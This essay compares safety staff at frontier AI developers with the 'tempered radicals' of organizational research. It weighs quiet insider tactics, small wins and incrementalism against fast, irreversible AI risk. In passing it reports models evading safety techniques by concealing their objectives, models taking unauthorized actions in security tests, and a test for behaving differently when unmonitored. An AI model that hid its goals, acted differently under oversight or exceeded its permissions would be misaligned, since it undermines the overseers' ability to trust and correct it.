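# Tempered radicals and internal change agents as models for AI safety staff

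## Safety staff at AI developers and the idea of the tempered radical

A tempered radical is an employee committed both to their organization and to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. The term comes from organizational research, where Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, used it for people who identify with their employer, stay, and keep trying to change it. An example is a geologist who enjoys her job at an oil company and hopes for promotion there, but argues in every planning round for getting out of oil.

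"Internal change agent" is the wider term, covering anyone who tries to change an organization's practices from inside, whether or not that is their assigned job. A nurse who persuades her ward to use a checklist before operations is an internal change agent, even if she has no quarrel with the hospital.

Safety staff are a recent and rather odd case. They work at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their job is to reduce the harm those models do. Some are alignment researchers, who try to make a model follow human values. Others test models for dangerous abilities, work on security or write policy. Some safety staff also think their own employer's course could end in catastrophe, which makes them look much like the geologist.

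### A cause the employer already professes

The comparison with the geologist fails in one respect. No oil company claims to exist in order to end the use of oil, so her cause is plainly not her employer's, but several AI developers profess safety as their mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, gives the company's legal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits everyone. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, they obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only that mission when deciding on safety and security, according to the Not For Private Gain campaign's *Update*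 (2026).

Shared language about safety helps safety staff because they can quote the company's own charter to its managers. But it also obscures disagreements about how much risk is acceptable and how fast to go, and a manager can overrule a researcher in the name of the mission they share.

It also means that the label fits only some safety staff. A researcher who thinks Anthropic is right to race, but wants it to race carefully, is an internal change agent at most. One who thinks nobody should be training the next model yet, but helps test it anyway, is much closer to Meyerson and Scully's type. The fit may also vary by company. Jacob Coxon, who did research on training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks well and race anyway. This is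 one departing employee's account, though he had worked at both companies.

### Why people who fear the technology help to build it

Some senior people at these companies share the fear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and the company has warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thinks the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is greater than 10 percent, and that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. Both were responding to Coxon's resignation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic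 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). People who post such things are not a random sample of their colleagues, but more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

Safety staff stay at AI developers partly because of the equipment. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Transformer is a publication on AI whose main funder also pays for much of AI safety research. No university can spend that much on training a model, and the developers keep their best models closed to outsiders. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry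 if they want to study the most advanced systems. That view is somewhat exaggerated, because some company employees report having little more access than academics. Pay is another reason to stay, since the average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

The rest of the answer is the argument that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI, it should be people who worry about it. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" in the belief that no competitor would behave as responsibly. Marks, who stayed, likewise said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

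The argument gives a worried individual a reason to take the job only if careful people inside a company change what the company does. If they do not, the worried researcher has merely added skilled labor to the race to develop AI. Whether they do is an empirical question about influence in organizations, which is why the research on tempered radicals is relevant.

### What safety staff can and cannot decide

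Safety staff at AI developers advise the few executives who make the decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on catastrophic risks, makes this arrangement fairly explicit. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for each model, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still relies on the framework to handle the most serious risks. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. However, a safety committee in the nonprofit foundation that controls the company can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. An ordinary researcher who finds a dangerous ability in a model therefore has to persuade a group of senior colleagues,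 who then have to persuade Altman.

Anthropic's arrangement is harder to trace. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Employees get a special class of shares that carries votes only on certain limited matters. Even so, after a close reading, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So employees have some formal power, but only when they side with the founders.

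The company's written safety policy has also come to rely more on judgment. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic released a substantially rewritten version. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the new policy's design principle and counts veto points for top executives, the board and the trust before large advances in capability among the few commitments that matter. In April Anthropic also authorized the trust to request outside review of the company's risk reports. These changes may be sensible, but a policy built on judgment favors whoever has influence with the people making the decisions, whereas even a junior employee can point to a fixed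 rule.

Safety staff have more say over what they study, within limits. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed research papers for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments concerned appearances. He said people also avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared.

### Leaving, complaining and being absorbed

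The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses to an organization in decline. One is exit, as when an accountant who finds false entries in the books takes a job elsewhere. The other is voice, as when she stays and reports the entries to the audit committee. Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organization loses their complaints. But a complaint also gets more attention when the person making it could easily leave. Loyalty, in Hirschman's scheme, keeps people from leaving long enough to try voice.

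Leaving an employer works best as a signal when there is somewhere better to go. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and eventually concluded that neither was acting responsibly. If every frontier developer is in the same race, a researcher who changes employers does not slow it down. A researcher who leaves the industry loses the ability to push for change from inside, and any access to models that came with the job.

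Staying also carries the risk of co-optation, in which an organization absorbs its critics in a way that removes the threat they posed. For example, a factory manager might put the loudest critic of working conditions on a committee that meets four times a year and decides nothing, and the critic stops organizing. Transformer's article accuses AI developers of a version of this, which it calls "safety-washing." Company leaders warn that their models could be catastrophic, then point to their safety research as the reason to trust them with building the models quickly. On this account, employing safety researchers helps the company even if the researchers never change their minds.

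Decoupling is a gap between an organization's formal policies and what it does, or between what it does and the result it claims to seek. The first kind occurs when a plant's rules let any worker stop the production line but foremen punish those who do. The second occurs when every employee takes the required safety course and the accident rate doesn't change. AI developers could end up with the second kind without acting in bad faith. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline as a result. A team could then run every test the policy requires and learn less from each one.

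### The companies in late 2026

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record SpaceX had set in June (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure of a year before. Mowshowitz, using a slightly lower number, put growth over the previous quarter at 45 percent and called it "not good", which suggests how much people expect of these companies.

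OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it announced earlier in the year that it had confidentially filed for an IPO (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In August its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner, just as Anthropic was overtaking it on revenue (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the 2027 date in November. Most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from business customers, for whom it competes with Anthropic (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

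Anthropic's employees own a large stake in the company. At the end of September, it had about 5,300 employees, whose equity was worth a reported $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages roughly $44 million each, but the equity is very unevenly spread. Cameron cites estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and that about 600 early staff hold more than $100 million. It is hard to say how this wealth influences a worried researcher, because someone with $10 million can afford to resign on principle but also loses money if the company slows down and its share price falls.

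New models arrive quickly. Mowshowitz's list of reasons for Anthropic's weak quarter included complaints about three successive versions of a single model line, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had taken unauthorized actions during security tests. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released. Safety rules also change quickly. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its safety policy on February 24, and the current version, 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), took effect on July 8.

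Competition has also affected developers' safety rules. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might release a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. It had earlier promised to release nothing above "medium" risk. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. On this reading, a safety researcher there who asks for a delay is asking for something that the company's leaders have told investors could make the business fail.

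### What has to match for the findings to carry over

A finding about tempered radicals in an ordinary firm applies to safety staff only if the conditions that made it true also hold at AI developers. The following conditions are the most likely to matter.

1. Speed of change. Patient persuasion over ten years is of little use if the model that matters ships next spring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit AI tester Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

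2. Size and reversibility of the harm. An employer that ignores good advice can usually take it later, at some cost. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and after an extinction there is no later.

3. Whether managers share the stated goal. If they do, staff mainly need good evidence and a hearing. If managers profess safety chiefly for the benefit of customers and recruits, evidence alone will not move them and staff need leverage.

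4. Bargaining power of staff. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and a revolt by employees, together with pressure from investors, brought him back within four days. Staff can evidently force a reversal when they act together. On that occasion they wanted what the investors wanted, and a demand to delay a profitable model would be a harder test.

5. Secrecy. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well such companies are governed, because the law requires them to publish so little. Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether a safety team changed anything, and it can keep the team from showing that it did.

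6. Outside allies. An employee with a regulator or a journalist to turn to is in a stronger position than one without. Company safety policies have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI notes, so officials now have some reason to care when a company breaks its own. The field's independent organizations are a less certain help. Transformer describes funders, outside evaluators and company researchers who share friends, former employers and sometimes homes, and allies that close may be slow to embarrass one another.

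## What interviews with tempered radicals found

Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully began studying tempered radicals as graduate students in the late 1980s. Meyerson (2004) recalls in *The Tempered Radicals* that they started with 30 interviews, with people as different as neurosurgeons, college officials and secretaries. Their 1995 paper, *Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, draws on interviews, conversations, archival reports and their personal reflections. They had some reason to include themselves, since both worked at business schools by then and feminism in organizations was one of their subjects.

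In 1995 Meyerson interviewed 182 people in three companies, plus 56 other professionals who described themselves as change agents. Her book *Tempered Radicals* (2001) is based on those interviews. *Radical Change, the Quiet Way*, her Harvard Business Review article from the same year, describes four of the tactics. Most of the people in the article want their employer to treat women and minorities better, demand fewer working hours or waste less, and none of them thinks the employer's product might kill everyone.

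### Ambivalence as a position to keep

Researchers use "ambivalent" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it describes someone who can't decide. Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues (2014), in *Ambivalence in Organizations*, define ambivalence as having positive and negative orientations toward the same thing at the same time, and a person can be quite clear about both. A doctor can love her hospital and think its treatment of poor patients is a disgrace, without doubting either.

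Ambivalence is uncomfortable, and people look for a way out of it. *Tempered Radicalism*, a briefing from the Center for Gender in Organizations at Simmons, says they may leave the organization or assimilate to it. Either choice restores a sense of consistency, but people lose their influence as insiders if they leave and their reason for using it if they assimilate. Meyerson and Scully therefore treated ambivalence as something to sustain. An insider who keeps some distance from her employer can start changes that managers would refuse from a more radical outsider.

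A compromise may be less of a strain, but it can lose the original objection. Suppose a company wants to release a model on Monday and one researcher thinks nobody should release it at all. If she persuades herself that a two-week delay is the right answer, she will feel better, but there will be nobody left who objects to the release. A tempered radical might also ask for the two weeks, because she can get them, but she would still believe the release was wrong and would ask for more at the next opportunity.

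Ashforth and colleagues distinguish four responses to strong ambivalence. A person can avoid thinking about the conflict, let one side dominate, compromise between the two sides, or fully accept both, which they call holism. Meyerson and Scully's ideal tempered radical is holistic in her beliefs, although her daily conduct may look much like compromise.

The two papers differ on what counts as success. Ashforth and colleagues judge a response's effectiveness by how much it reduces the intensity of ambivalence, so they could count an employee who stopped caring about her cause as a success, while Meyerson and Scully would count her as a loss. It is also unclear whether ambivalence makes people better at their work. The studies that Ashforth and colleagues cite link it to greater creativity and better decisions by chief executives, but also to resistance to change and a tendency to commit corporate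 crimes. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether tempered radicals who stay ambivalent achieve more.

### What the position costs

Keeping both commitments exposes a person to charges of hypocrisy from both sides. Managers hear her defend the company to outsiders and criticize it in meetings, while friends who share her cause wonder why she takes the salary. Ashforth and colleagues distinguish hypocrisy, a mismatch between words and deeds that an observer usually notices, from ambivalence, which is a matter of thoughts and feelings. But ambivalence can lead to behavior that looks hypocritical to colleagues, who see only the behavior.

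Isolation is another problem for tempered radicals. One told Meyerson, "You can't keep sane on your own." Another, Barbara Waugh, a manager at Hewlett-Packard, found in the late 1990s that the employees who cared about the environment were scattered around the world, each among colleagues who didn't. She called these employees "tokens" and thought they could change nothing until they found each other.

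Holding back is also an emotional strain. The Harvard Business Review article describes a Black executive, under the pseudonym Peter Grant, who spent 30 years at a West Coast bank trying to bring in more women and minorities. He put up with racial slurs and waited longer than his peers for promotions, and with each promotion someone told him the job was too big for him. He was often angry. When minority employees threatened to quit, he talked them out of it by saying nothing would change if they left.

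### How a critic comes to conform

The last danger Meyerson and Scully describe is co-optation, as experienced by the person it happens to. That person may never feel that they are giving in.

The Simmons briefing describes a woman who wanted her employer to provide child care at work and wondered whether to raise it now or after reaching a more senior position. If she spoke up now, she might become known as a strident advocate and miss the promotion. Waiting could be sensible for that reason, but she might then put off her concerns for too long.

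If she waits, she has to pass as someone who fits in, through small acts such as laughing at a sexist joke. Each time she does this, she reinforces the norms that make the workplace difficult for women, and her colleagues come to expect the same of her next time. When she gets the promotion, there is another one above it, so she has as much reason to wait as before, and she also has more to lose.

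In the meantime she learns to talk like the people she wants to persuade. She argues for child care in terms of staff turnover and the cost of hiring, because her managers think in those terms. Meyerson and Scully thought that a tempered radical has to speak this language, but that doing so can change what she thinks. If she only argues about turnover, she gets out of the habit of arguing about fairness. If someone then produces figures showing that child care doesn't reduce turnover, she has no other argument ready.

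Carol Cohn described this happening to her in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), an account of a year she spent among American nuclear strategists. She learned their vocabulary so that they would take her seriously. The more fluent she became, the harder she found it to express her own values, because the vocabulary was about weapons and had no terms for peace. An AI researcher who learns to discuss catastrophe only in terms of thresholds and mitigations could have the same experience.

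Being accepted is also pleasant. According to the Simmons briefing, white women may get more invitations to become insiders, and as they learn to be insiders, they may become less likely to use that position to press for wider changes. So the woman who waited may end up with the power to get the child care but little desire to use it for that.

The main protection Meyerson and Scully recommend against all this is contact with people outside the organization who share the cause. A tempered radical who loses touch with them has nobody to tell her that she has changed. This is worrying for safety staff whose friends mostly work at AI developers too. Meyerson also recommends small wins, meaning modest results that a person can achieve now, and says they may be the best antidote to co-optation because they remind people what they care about. That is plausible, but small wins can also reassure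 someone who has given up on anything larger. For example, an employee who has set up a successful recycling program may find it easier to stop questioning what her company makes.

### Four tactics, from quiet to open

In the Harvard Business Review article, Meyerson orders the four tactics by how openly they challenge the organization. The examples about AI developers below are hypothetical.

The quietest tactic is disruptive self-expression, in which people act in ways that feel right to them and that others notice. John Ziwak, a manager at a fast-growing maker of computer components, began leaving work by 6 p.m. to see his children and generally refused calls at home between 6:30 and 9. His boss wondered at first whether he was committed to the job, but Ziwak kept meeting his targets. Colleagues stopped scheduling him for late meetings and one by one adopted his hours, though the company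 never made this a formal rule.

A safety researcher might end every presentation, without being asked, with a list of the dangerous behaviors her tests could have missed. If colleagues copied her, managers might start to expect the list. But the tactic depends on breaking a norm. Expressing worry doesn't break one at a company whose chief executive talks openly about AI destroying humanity, though declining to work on a particular training run would.

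Another of Meyerson's examples of self-expression is Frances Conley, a neurosurgeon at Stanford who wore white lace socks with her surgical scrubs in the 1980s to show that a surgeon could be feminine. The socks got nurses and female residents talking. In 1991 Conley publicly announced her resignation in protest at sexism in the medical school. The story made national news, and Stanford investigated and removed the acting head of neurosurgery. Wearing the socks may have helped Conley keep going until then, but announcing her resignation led to his removal.

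Verbal jujitsu turns a remark back on the person who made it. Tom Novak, an openly gay executive at a financial company, heard a colleague complain before a meeting that gay people flaunt their lifestyle. Novak replied that the colleague had a big picture of his wife on his desk and seemed to be the one announcing his sexuality. The colleague conceded the point. Meyerson does not report whether the exchange had a lasting effect on the colleague's views.

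This may be the tactic best suited to AI developers, because their leaders have made so many public statements about safety. A manager might tell a researcher that the company can't delay a model because a less careful competitor would get there first. The researcher could ask what the company is doing this month that the competitor wouldn't. The manager can't dismiss the question without dismissing his own argument, but he could give a good answer and still release the model on schedule.

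Variable-term opportunism means being ready for sudden opportunities and creating others over time. Chris Morgan, who worked for a New York conglomerate, noticed that the cafeteria packed every sandwich in a Styrofoam box that people immediately threw away. He complimented the manager on the sandwiches and suggested wrapping them only on request, which would save her money. She agreed, and her staff later found 12 other wasteful practices to end.

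Meyerson's example of the longer kind comes from a company that resembles an AI developer. In 1995 Jane Adams took charge of a 100-person software division at an extremely fast-growing technology company that had not yet gone public. The chief executive was an autocrat who expected managers to copy him. Rather than argue with him, Adams delegated decisions, praised people who took initiative and let those who had done the work present it to the executives. Within a year several of her managers were leading in the same way, and employees elsewhere in the company were asking to transfer to her division. Meyerson reports no change in the chief executive, whereas a safety researcher usually needs to change a decision that the chief executive makes.

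An AI researcher using the short-term version might build a monitoring tool in advance, then offer it the same day a model does something alarming in a test, while colleagues are still worried. Someone using the longer-term version might have her own team write down a condition for stopping each experiment before starting it, and hope that people who move to other teams keep doing this.

Strategic alliance building is the most open of the four approaches. The management of a large professional services firm asked four senior women to find out why the firm had such trouble keeping female consultants. They found that the firm judged part-time staff, nearly all of them mothers, by the hours expected of full-time staff. Before proposing a remedy, they went to several male executives who regretted missing time with their families. With these men's support, the firm changed its evaluation system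 within months.

A safety researcher who wants to add a new pre-release test for AI agents might approach the sales staff, whose business customers are afraid of an agent deleting their files. Sales staff have influence that she lacks, but they also have their own reasons for helping. They might lose interest in any part of the test that covers behavior customers never see, such as whether a model acts differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

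Waugh's alliance at Hewlett-Packard was more daring. She had spent eight months planning a conference on environmental sustainability when the company canceled all conferences to save money. Several speakers came from important customers, so she renamed the conference a customer visit, got rid of the posters and told interested employees they were welcome. She was willing to lose her job over it. In September 1998, 150 people came. By 2004 the company had a network of about 500 employees working on sustainability and gave preference to suppliers with sound environmental practices. Waugh described the renaming as "smoke and mirrors". A method like that seems risky for safety staff, whose influence depends on others believing their reports.

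Meyerson writes that collective action works better than individuals acting alone when the goal is large and specific, such as a major shift in policy or resources. AI safety staff who want to delay a frontier model have a goal of this kind.

### What the interviews can and cannot show

The interviews are good evidence that tempered radicals exist in many occupations and describe similar difficulties, but much weaker evidence that their tactics work.

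One reason the interviews can't show how often quiet tactics work is that Meyerson's definition covers only people who like their job, want to succeed in it and are still there. An employee who tried the same tactics and lost her job, or gave up and left, would no longer fit it. Even if the tactics failed nine times in ten, a study of people who coped could still find many successes. The 56 professionals from outside the three companies had also described themselves as change agents, which people who think they have changed nothing are less likely to do. Nor is there a comparison group of similar employees who said nothing or fought openly.

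Most accounts of what tempered radicals achieved come from the radicals themselves or from colleagues who liked them. Meyerson changed the names in all but two of the article's cases. That was probably the only way to get candid answers, but it keeps anyone else from checking those accounts.

Grant tried to hire qualified minority candidates whenever he could and asked each person he hired to do the same. By the time he retired, more than 3,500 women and members of minorities had joined the bank. He may have made a large difference, but that figure doesn't measure it, because a large bank would have hired many women and members of minorities over 30 years without him. Estimating his effect would require knowing how many such people similar banks hired over the same period.

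None of the successes in the article required an employer to give up a profitable product. Morgan's idea saved the cafeteria money, Ziwak's department was as productive as before, and the consulting firm wanted to keep its female staff. A case in the Simmons briefing comes a little closer. A Jamaican marketing executive at a cosmetics company objected to advertisements that portrayed Caribbean women as housekeepers and nannies. The company quickly withdrew a number of campaigns, but it could still make new advertisements and sell the same cosmetics.

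Meyerson's tempered radicals specialize in gradual change. She distinguishes this from the drastic change that new technology, competition or a sudden abundance of resources can force on an organization, which is the kind AI developers are going through.

### Later studies of the idea

*Between authenticity and conformism* (Grima, 2011) came closer to a comparison. Grima interviewed 17 scholars at French business schools who were critical of business and management as their schools taught them. He found ten through their research and course descriptions. Several of those ten referred him to 14 others, seven of whom agreed to take part.

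Grima sorted the scholars into two groups. Seven were oppositional and thought their schools were beyond reform. Three of these fought management openly, and the other four taught critical material under neutral course titles. The other ten scholars were activists, who looked for proposals managers could accept, and most also organized colleagues.

The oppositional scholars changed little beyond a few individual cases. One stopped the harassment of a colleague, but the scholars' attacks on school rankings had no effect. Several lost their places in research laboratories, and several said the school would have fired them if students hadn't liked their courses. The activists got courses on diversity and environmental responsibility into the curriculum, and one set up a working group on psychological risks to staff.

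This is weak evidence for the quieter approach, because the activists also disagreed with their schools less. One told Grima that "tension" was too strong a word and preferred to speak of a contradiction. They also tended to have open-minded managers, and they asked for things that a school could grant while improving its image. Their tactics may have worked, or they may simply have wanted less from more receptive people. Seventeen interviews aren't enough to tell which, especially since the scholars reported their own results.

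The people with the most influence had the mildest objections. If the same holds at AI developers, executives will tend to listen to the safety staff who already agree with them about most things. Those staff members' successes will then be little evidence of what a researcher who opposed the next model could achieve.

In *Driving change from within*, Alt (2024) counts tempered radicals among "insider social change agents", along with champions, reformers and activists. In *No job title required* (August 2026), Alt, Heucher and Soderstrom drew on a review of more than 400 articles and books, and Scully contributed to the research. They still recommend small wins, but as steps in a larger plan that senior leaders support. Without that support, they write, efforts stall or the people behind them burn out. They also say that the incremental approaches that once seemed prudent are no longer enough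 for climate and inequality. This is a change of emphasis from Meyerson's 2001 advice to trust in patience, though it is a judgment about how urgent the problems are, which the review did not test.

Alt and colleagues also warn about the business language that tempered radicals use to win support. When employees have to justify every proposal by the company's existing measures of success, they may scale back their most ambitious ideas before anyone tries them. The mobile banking service M-PESA began as a small social responsibility project that didn't interest the directors, and it survived only because its team found money outside the company. Safety staff could probably fund a research project that way, but it is harder to see who would pay a frontier developer to hold back a model.

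## Small wins and risks that may be sudden and irreversible

Meyerson advises tempered radicals to pursue small wins, an idea best known from the work of the organizational psychologist Karl Weick. *Small Wins* (Weick, 1984) defines a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance." A hospital achieves one by installing a sink at the door of every ward, but not by resolving to end infections, because it hasn't finished anything yet.

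Weick wrote about problems such as hunger, crime and pollution. A city that fails to reduce crime this year can try again next year. His advice to pursue small wins may suit safety staff less well, because they might not get a second attempt.

### Why large problems overwhelm people

Weick thought people often describe social problems on too large a scale to do anything about them. He explained this by arousal, which in psychology means roughly how alert and tense a person is. Arousal improves performance up to a point and then makes it worse, and that point comes sooner on difficult tasks. Highly aroused people notice less of what is around them, fall back on whatever they learned first, and treat new situations as familiar.

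Calling a problem grave helps people who already know what to do. Firefighters, for example, may work faster when they hear that children are in the building, because they have practiced the rescue many times. But calling a problem grave hinders people who still have to work out a solution, as people facing social problems usually do.

Weick's remedy was to make the problem smaller. Failing at a modest task does little harm, and people can see that they have the skills for it. A researcher may not know where to begin if her task is to stop AI from killing everyone, but she probably will if it is to get one test for deception into the next release.

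Small wins can also revive people who have given up. The community organizer Saul Alinsky once persuaded a demoralized neighborhood group to picket for the return of a medical service for infants, knowing that the authorities would grant it if anyone asked. The group got the service, and the victory energized its members, even though they hadn't needed to picket. Safety staff could feel just as encouraged after campaigning for a test that their managers already planned to adopt.

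Weick's rule of thumb was that people who can tolerate high arousal should go for big wins. That may include some safety staff who have thought about extinction every working day for years. He also conceded that his small-wins approach contains "a grain of denial", which he considered useful because it calms people enough to think. Some denial is reasonable when the large problem will still be there next year, but it is more dangerous when the problem has a deadline.

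### Why completed steps last and attract allies

Weick borrowed a fable to explain why small wins are stable. Someone has to count a thousand sheets of paper, and each interruption makes them lose count. If they count the sheets in one sequence, they can lose a count of up to 999. If they put the sheets into stacks of 100, they lose at most 108, because they only have to recount nine stacks and 99 loose sheets. If they also divide the stacks of 100 into stacks of ten, they lose at most 27.

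Weick used the Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution as an example of a campaign that needs everything to happen at once. It required a great deal of coordination and could fail if a few supporters defected. He thought that a finished small win survives a change of government or the departure of the person who achieved it.

He thought small wins also make further wins easier. New allies bring their own ideas, and people who seem to be winning attract resources. Opponents often ignore small changes because they assume that large effects need large causes. When opponents lose, they give up little, and they can accept a specific result without accepting the values behind it. Each attempt also shows who objects and how strongly, which a campaigner can rarely know in advance.

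Weick overstated the case when he wrote that small wins "cannot unravel," because people can reverse them. Anthropic's original commitment to pause was a concrete, written result, but the company has since rewritten the policy that contained it. Executives can undo an internal rule much more easily than they can undo a law. A habit that engineers have adopted for their own reasons may also outlast an internal rule.

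Small wins seldom form an orderly plan. Weick described them as scattered and driven by opportunity, with at most a common direction. People gather them into a coherent story afterward. The lack of a plan is harmless when each win is useful by itself, but it is a serious weakness when the wins have to fit together.

### The historical cases

Weick's best political case is the early history of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, had a mandate to clean up the whole environment. He found an obscure law, about 80 years old, that let him sue cities over water pollution, and he announced five major lawsuits on the agency's first day. The agency made quick progress and went on to a long series of successes. But Ruckelshaus had powers that an employee trying to persuade an executive usually lacks, because he ran the agency and could take polluters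 to court.

Other cases involve people with less authority. In 1972 a gay liberation group got the Library of Congress to stop classifying books on homosexuality under abnormal sexual relations. Feminists had more success changing sexist language than passing the Equal Rights Amendment. Weick hoped such changes would attract allies and alter how people think, but he gave no evidence that changing language brought legal equality any closer.

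The best numbers come from Samuel Hollander's 1965 study of five DuPont plants that made rayon yarn. At one of them, the cost of a pound of rayon fell from 53.51 cents in 1929 to 17.55 cents in 1951. Technical changes produced about three quarters of the savings across the plants, and most of these changes were minor, such as bringing in forklift trucks. Minor changes accounted for at least 79 percent of the savings from technical change at four plants, and 46 percent at the fifth, a new plant with a new product.

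That exception matters for AI because both the product and the ways of making it safe are new. Hollander also found that useful minor changes had almost stopped 10 to 15 years after a major one. Small improvements may therefore depend on an occasional large one. If so, safety staff could refine today's tests for years and still need someone to invent a better method.

One of Weick's examples is the Pittsburgh Steelers football team, which had won 88 games and lost 27 under coach Chuck Noll. The Steelers won 59 and lost one against teams with losing records, and won 29 and lost 26 against teams with winning records. Weick concluded that they became great by reliably winning the easy games, and did no better than anyone else in the hard ones. The second claim is wrong, since an average team would lose more often than it won against winning teams. The comparison also breaks down for irreversible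 catastrophes, because a civilization can't make up for one with small wins the way the Steelers made up for 26 hard losses with easy victories.

Like Meyerson's interviews, these cases are mostly successes, so they can't show how often the strategy works.

### Lindblom and the need for feedback

Charles Lindblom had defended small steps in government 25 years earlier, in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that nobody has the time, knowledge or intellect to settle their goals, examine every possible policy and choose the best on a complex problem, as many experts then thought officials should. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the existing one, pick one, see what happens and adjust it, an approach called incrementalism.

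For example, a city that wants fewer traffic deaths might lower the speed limit on one road. If deaths fall, it can lower the limit on other roads, and if drivers move to a more dangerous street, it can restore the old limit. The city can do this without a complete theory of traffic, as long as it sees the result soon enough to use it and can reverse its decision.

Pal (2011), in *Assessing incrementalism*, identifies the ability to reverse decisions as one of incrementalism's basic assumptions and thinks later research has weakened that assumption. Early decisions can commit people to a path that becomes hard to leave. An AI developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't get them back from everyone who has copied them.

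Lindblom also assumed that every important interest has a watchdog somewhere in the system, so that if one official overlooks something, another will object. Safety staff are a kind of watchdog for people outside the company who would be harmed by its models, but the executives they watch decide whether to promote them.

In a 1953 book with the political scientist Robert Dahl, Lindblom also counted larger changes as incremental if people understood their consequences about as well as those of carrying on as before. By that standard, training a much more capable model is a large step, even if the engineers only repeat last year's procedure with more chips. Delaying the training for a month is a small step, because its main consequences are a known loss of revenue and perhaps of competitive position. A safety researcher could fairly describe the delay to an executive as the cautious, incremental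 option.

Executives might not proceed in small steps. Pal suggests that leaders who know little about the consequences may still take big risks if they want to look decisive and face few institutional constraints. That could leave safety staff adjusting one test at a time while the company makes large jumps in its models' capabilities.

### When small steps fail

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror wrote one of the earliest replies to Lindblom, *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). He argued that small changes are enough only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. Otherwise officials keep adjusting a policy they ought to replace. He also worried that Lindblom had given them a respectable excuse for inertia. Lindblom answered in 1979 that a rapid series of small changes can transform a policy sooner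 than rare large reforms can.

AI developers seem to fail at least two of Dror's conditions. The problem changes with each generation of models, and some of the methods for dealing with it become less effective as models get better at evading them. People disagree about whether present policies are satisfactory, but Hubinger's view that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence suggests they are not. Lindblom's answer is still partly persuasive, because companies that revise their safety rules every few months can move fast if they want to.

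In *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979), Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner raised two problems with learning from small steps. Some policies have no effect until they pass a threshold, and others have effects that appear only after a long delay. In either case, a person who takes a small step and looks at the result can learn the wrong lesson.

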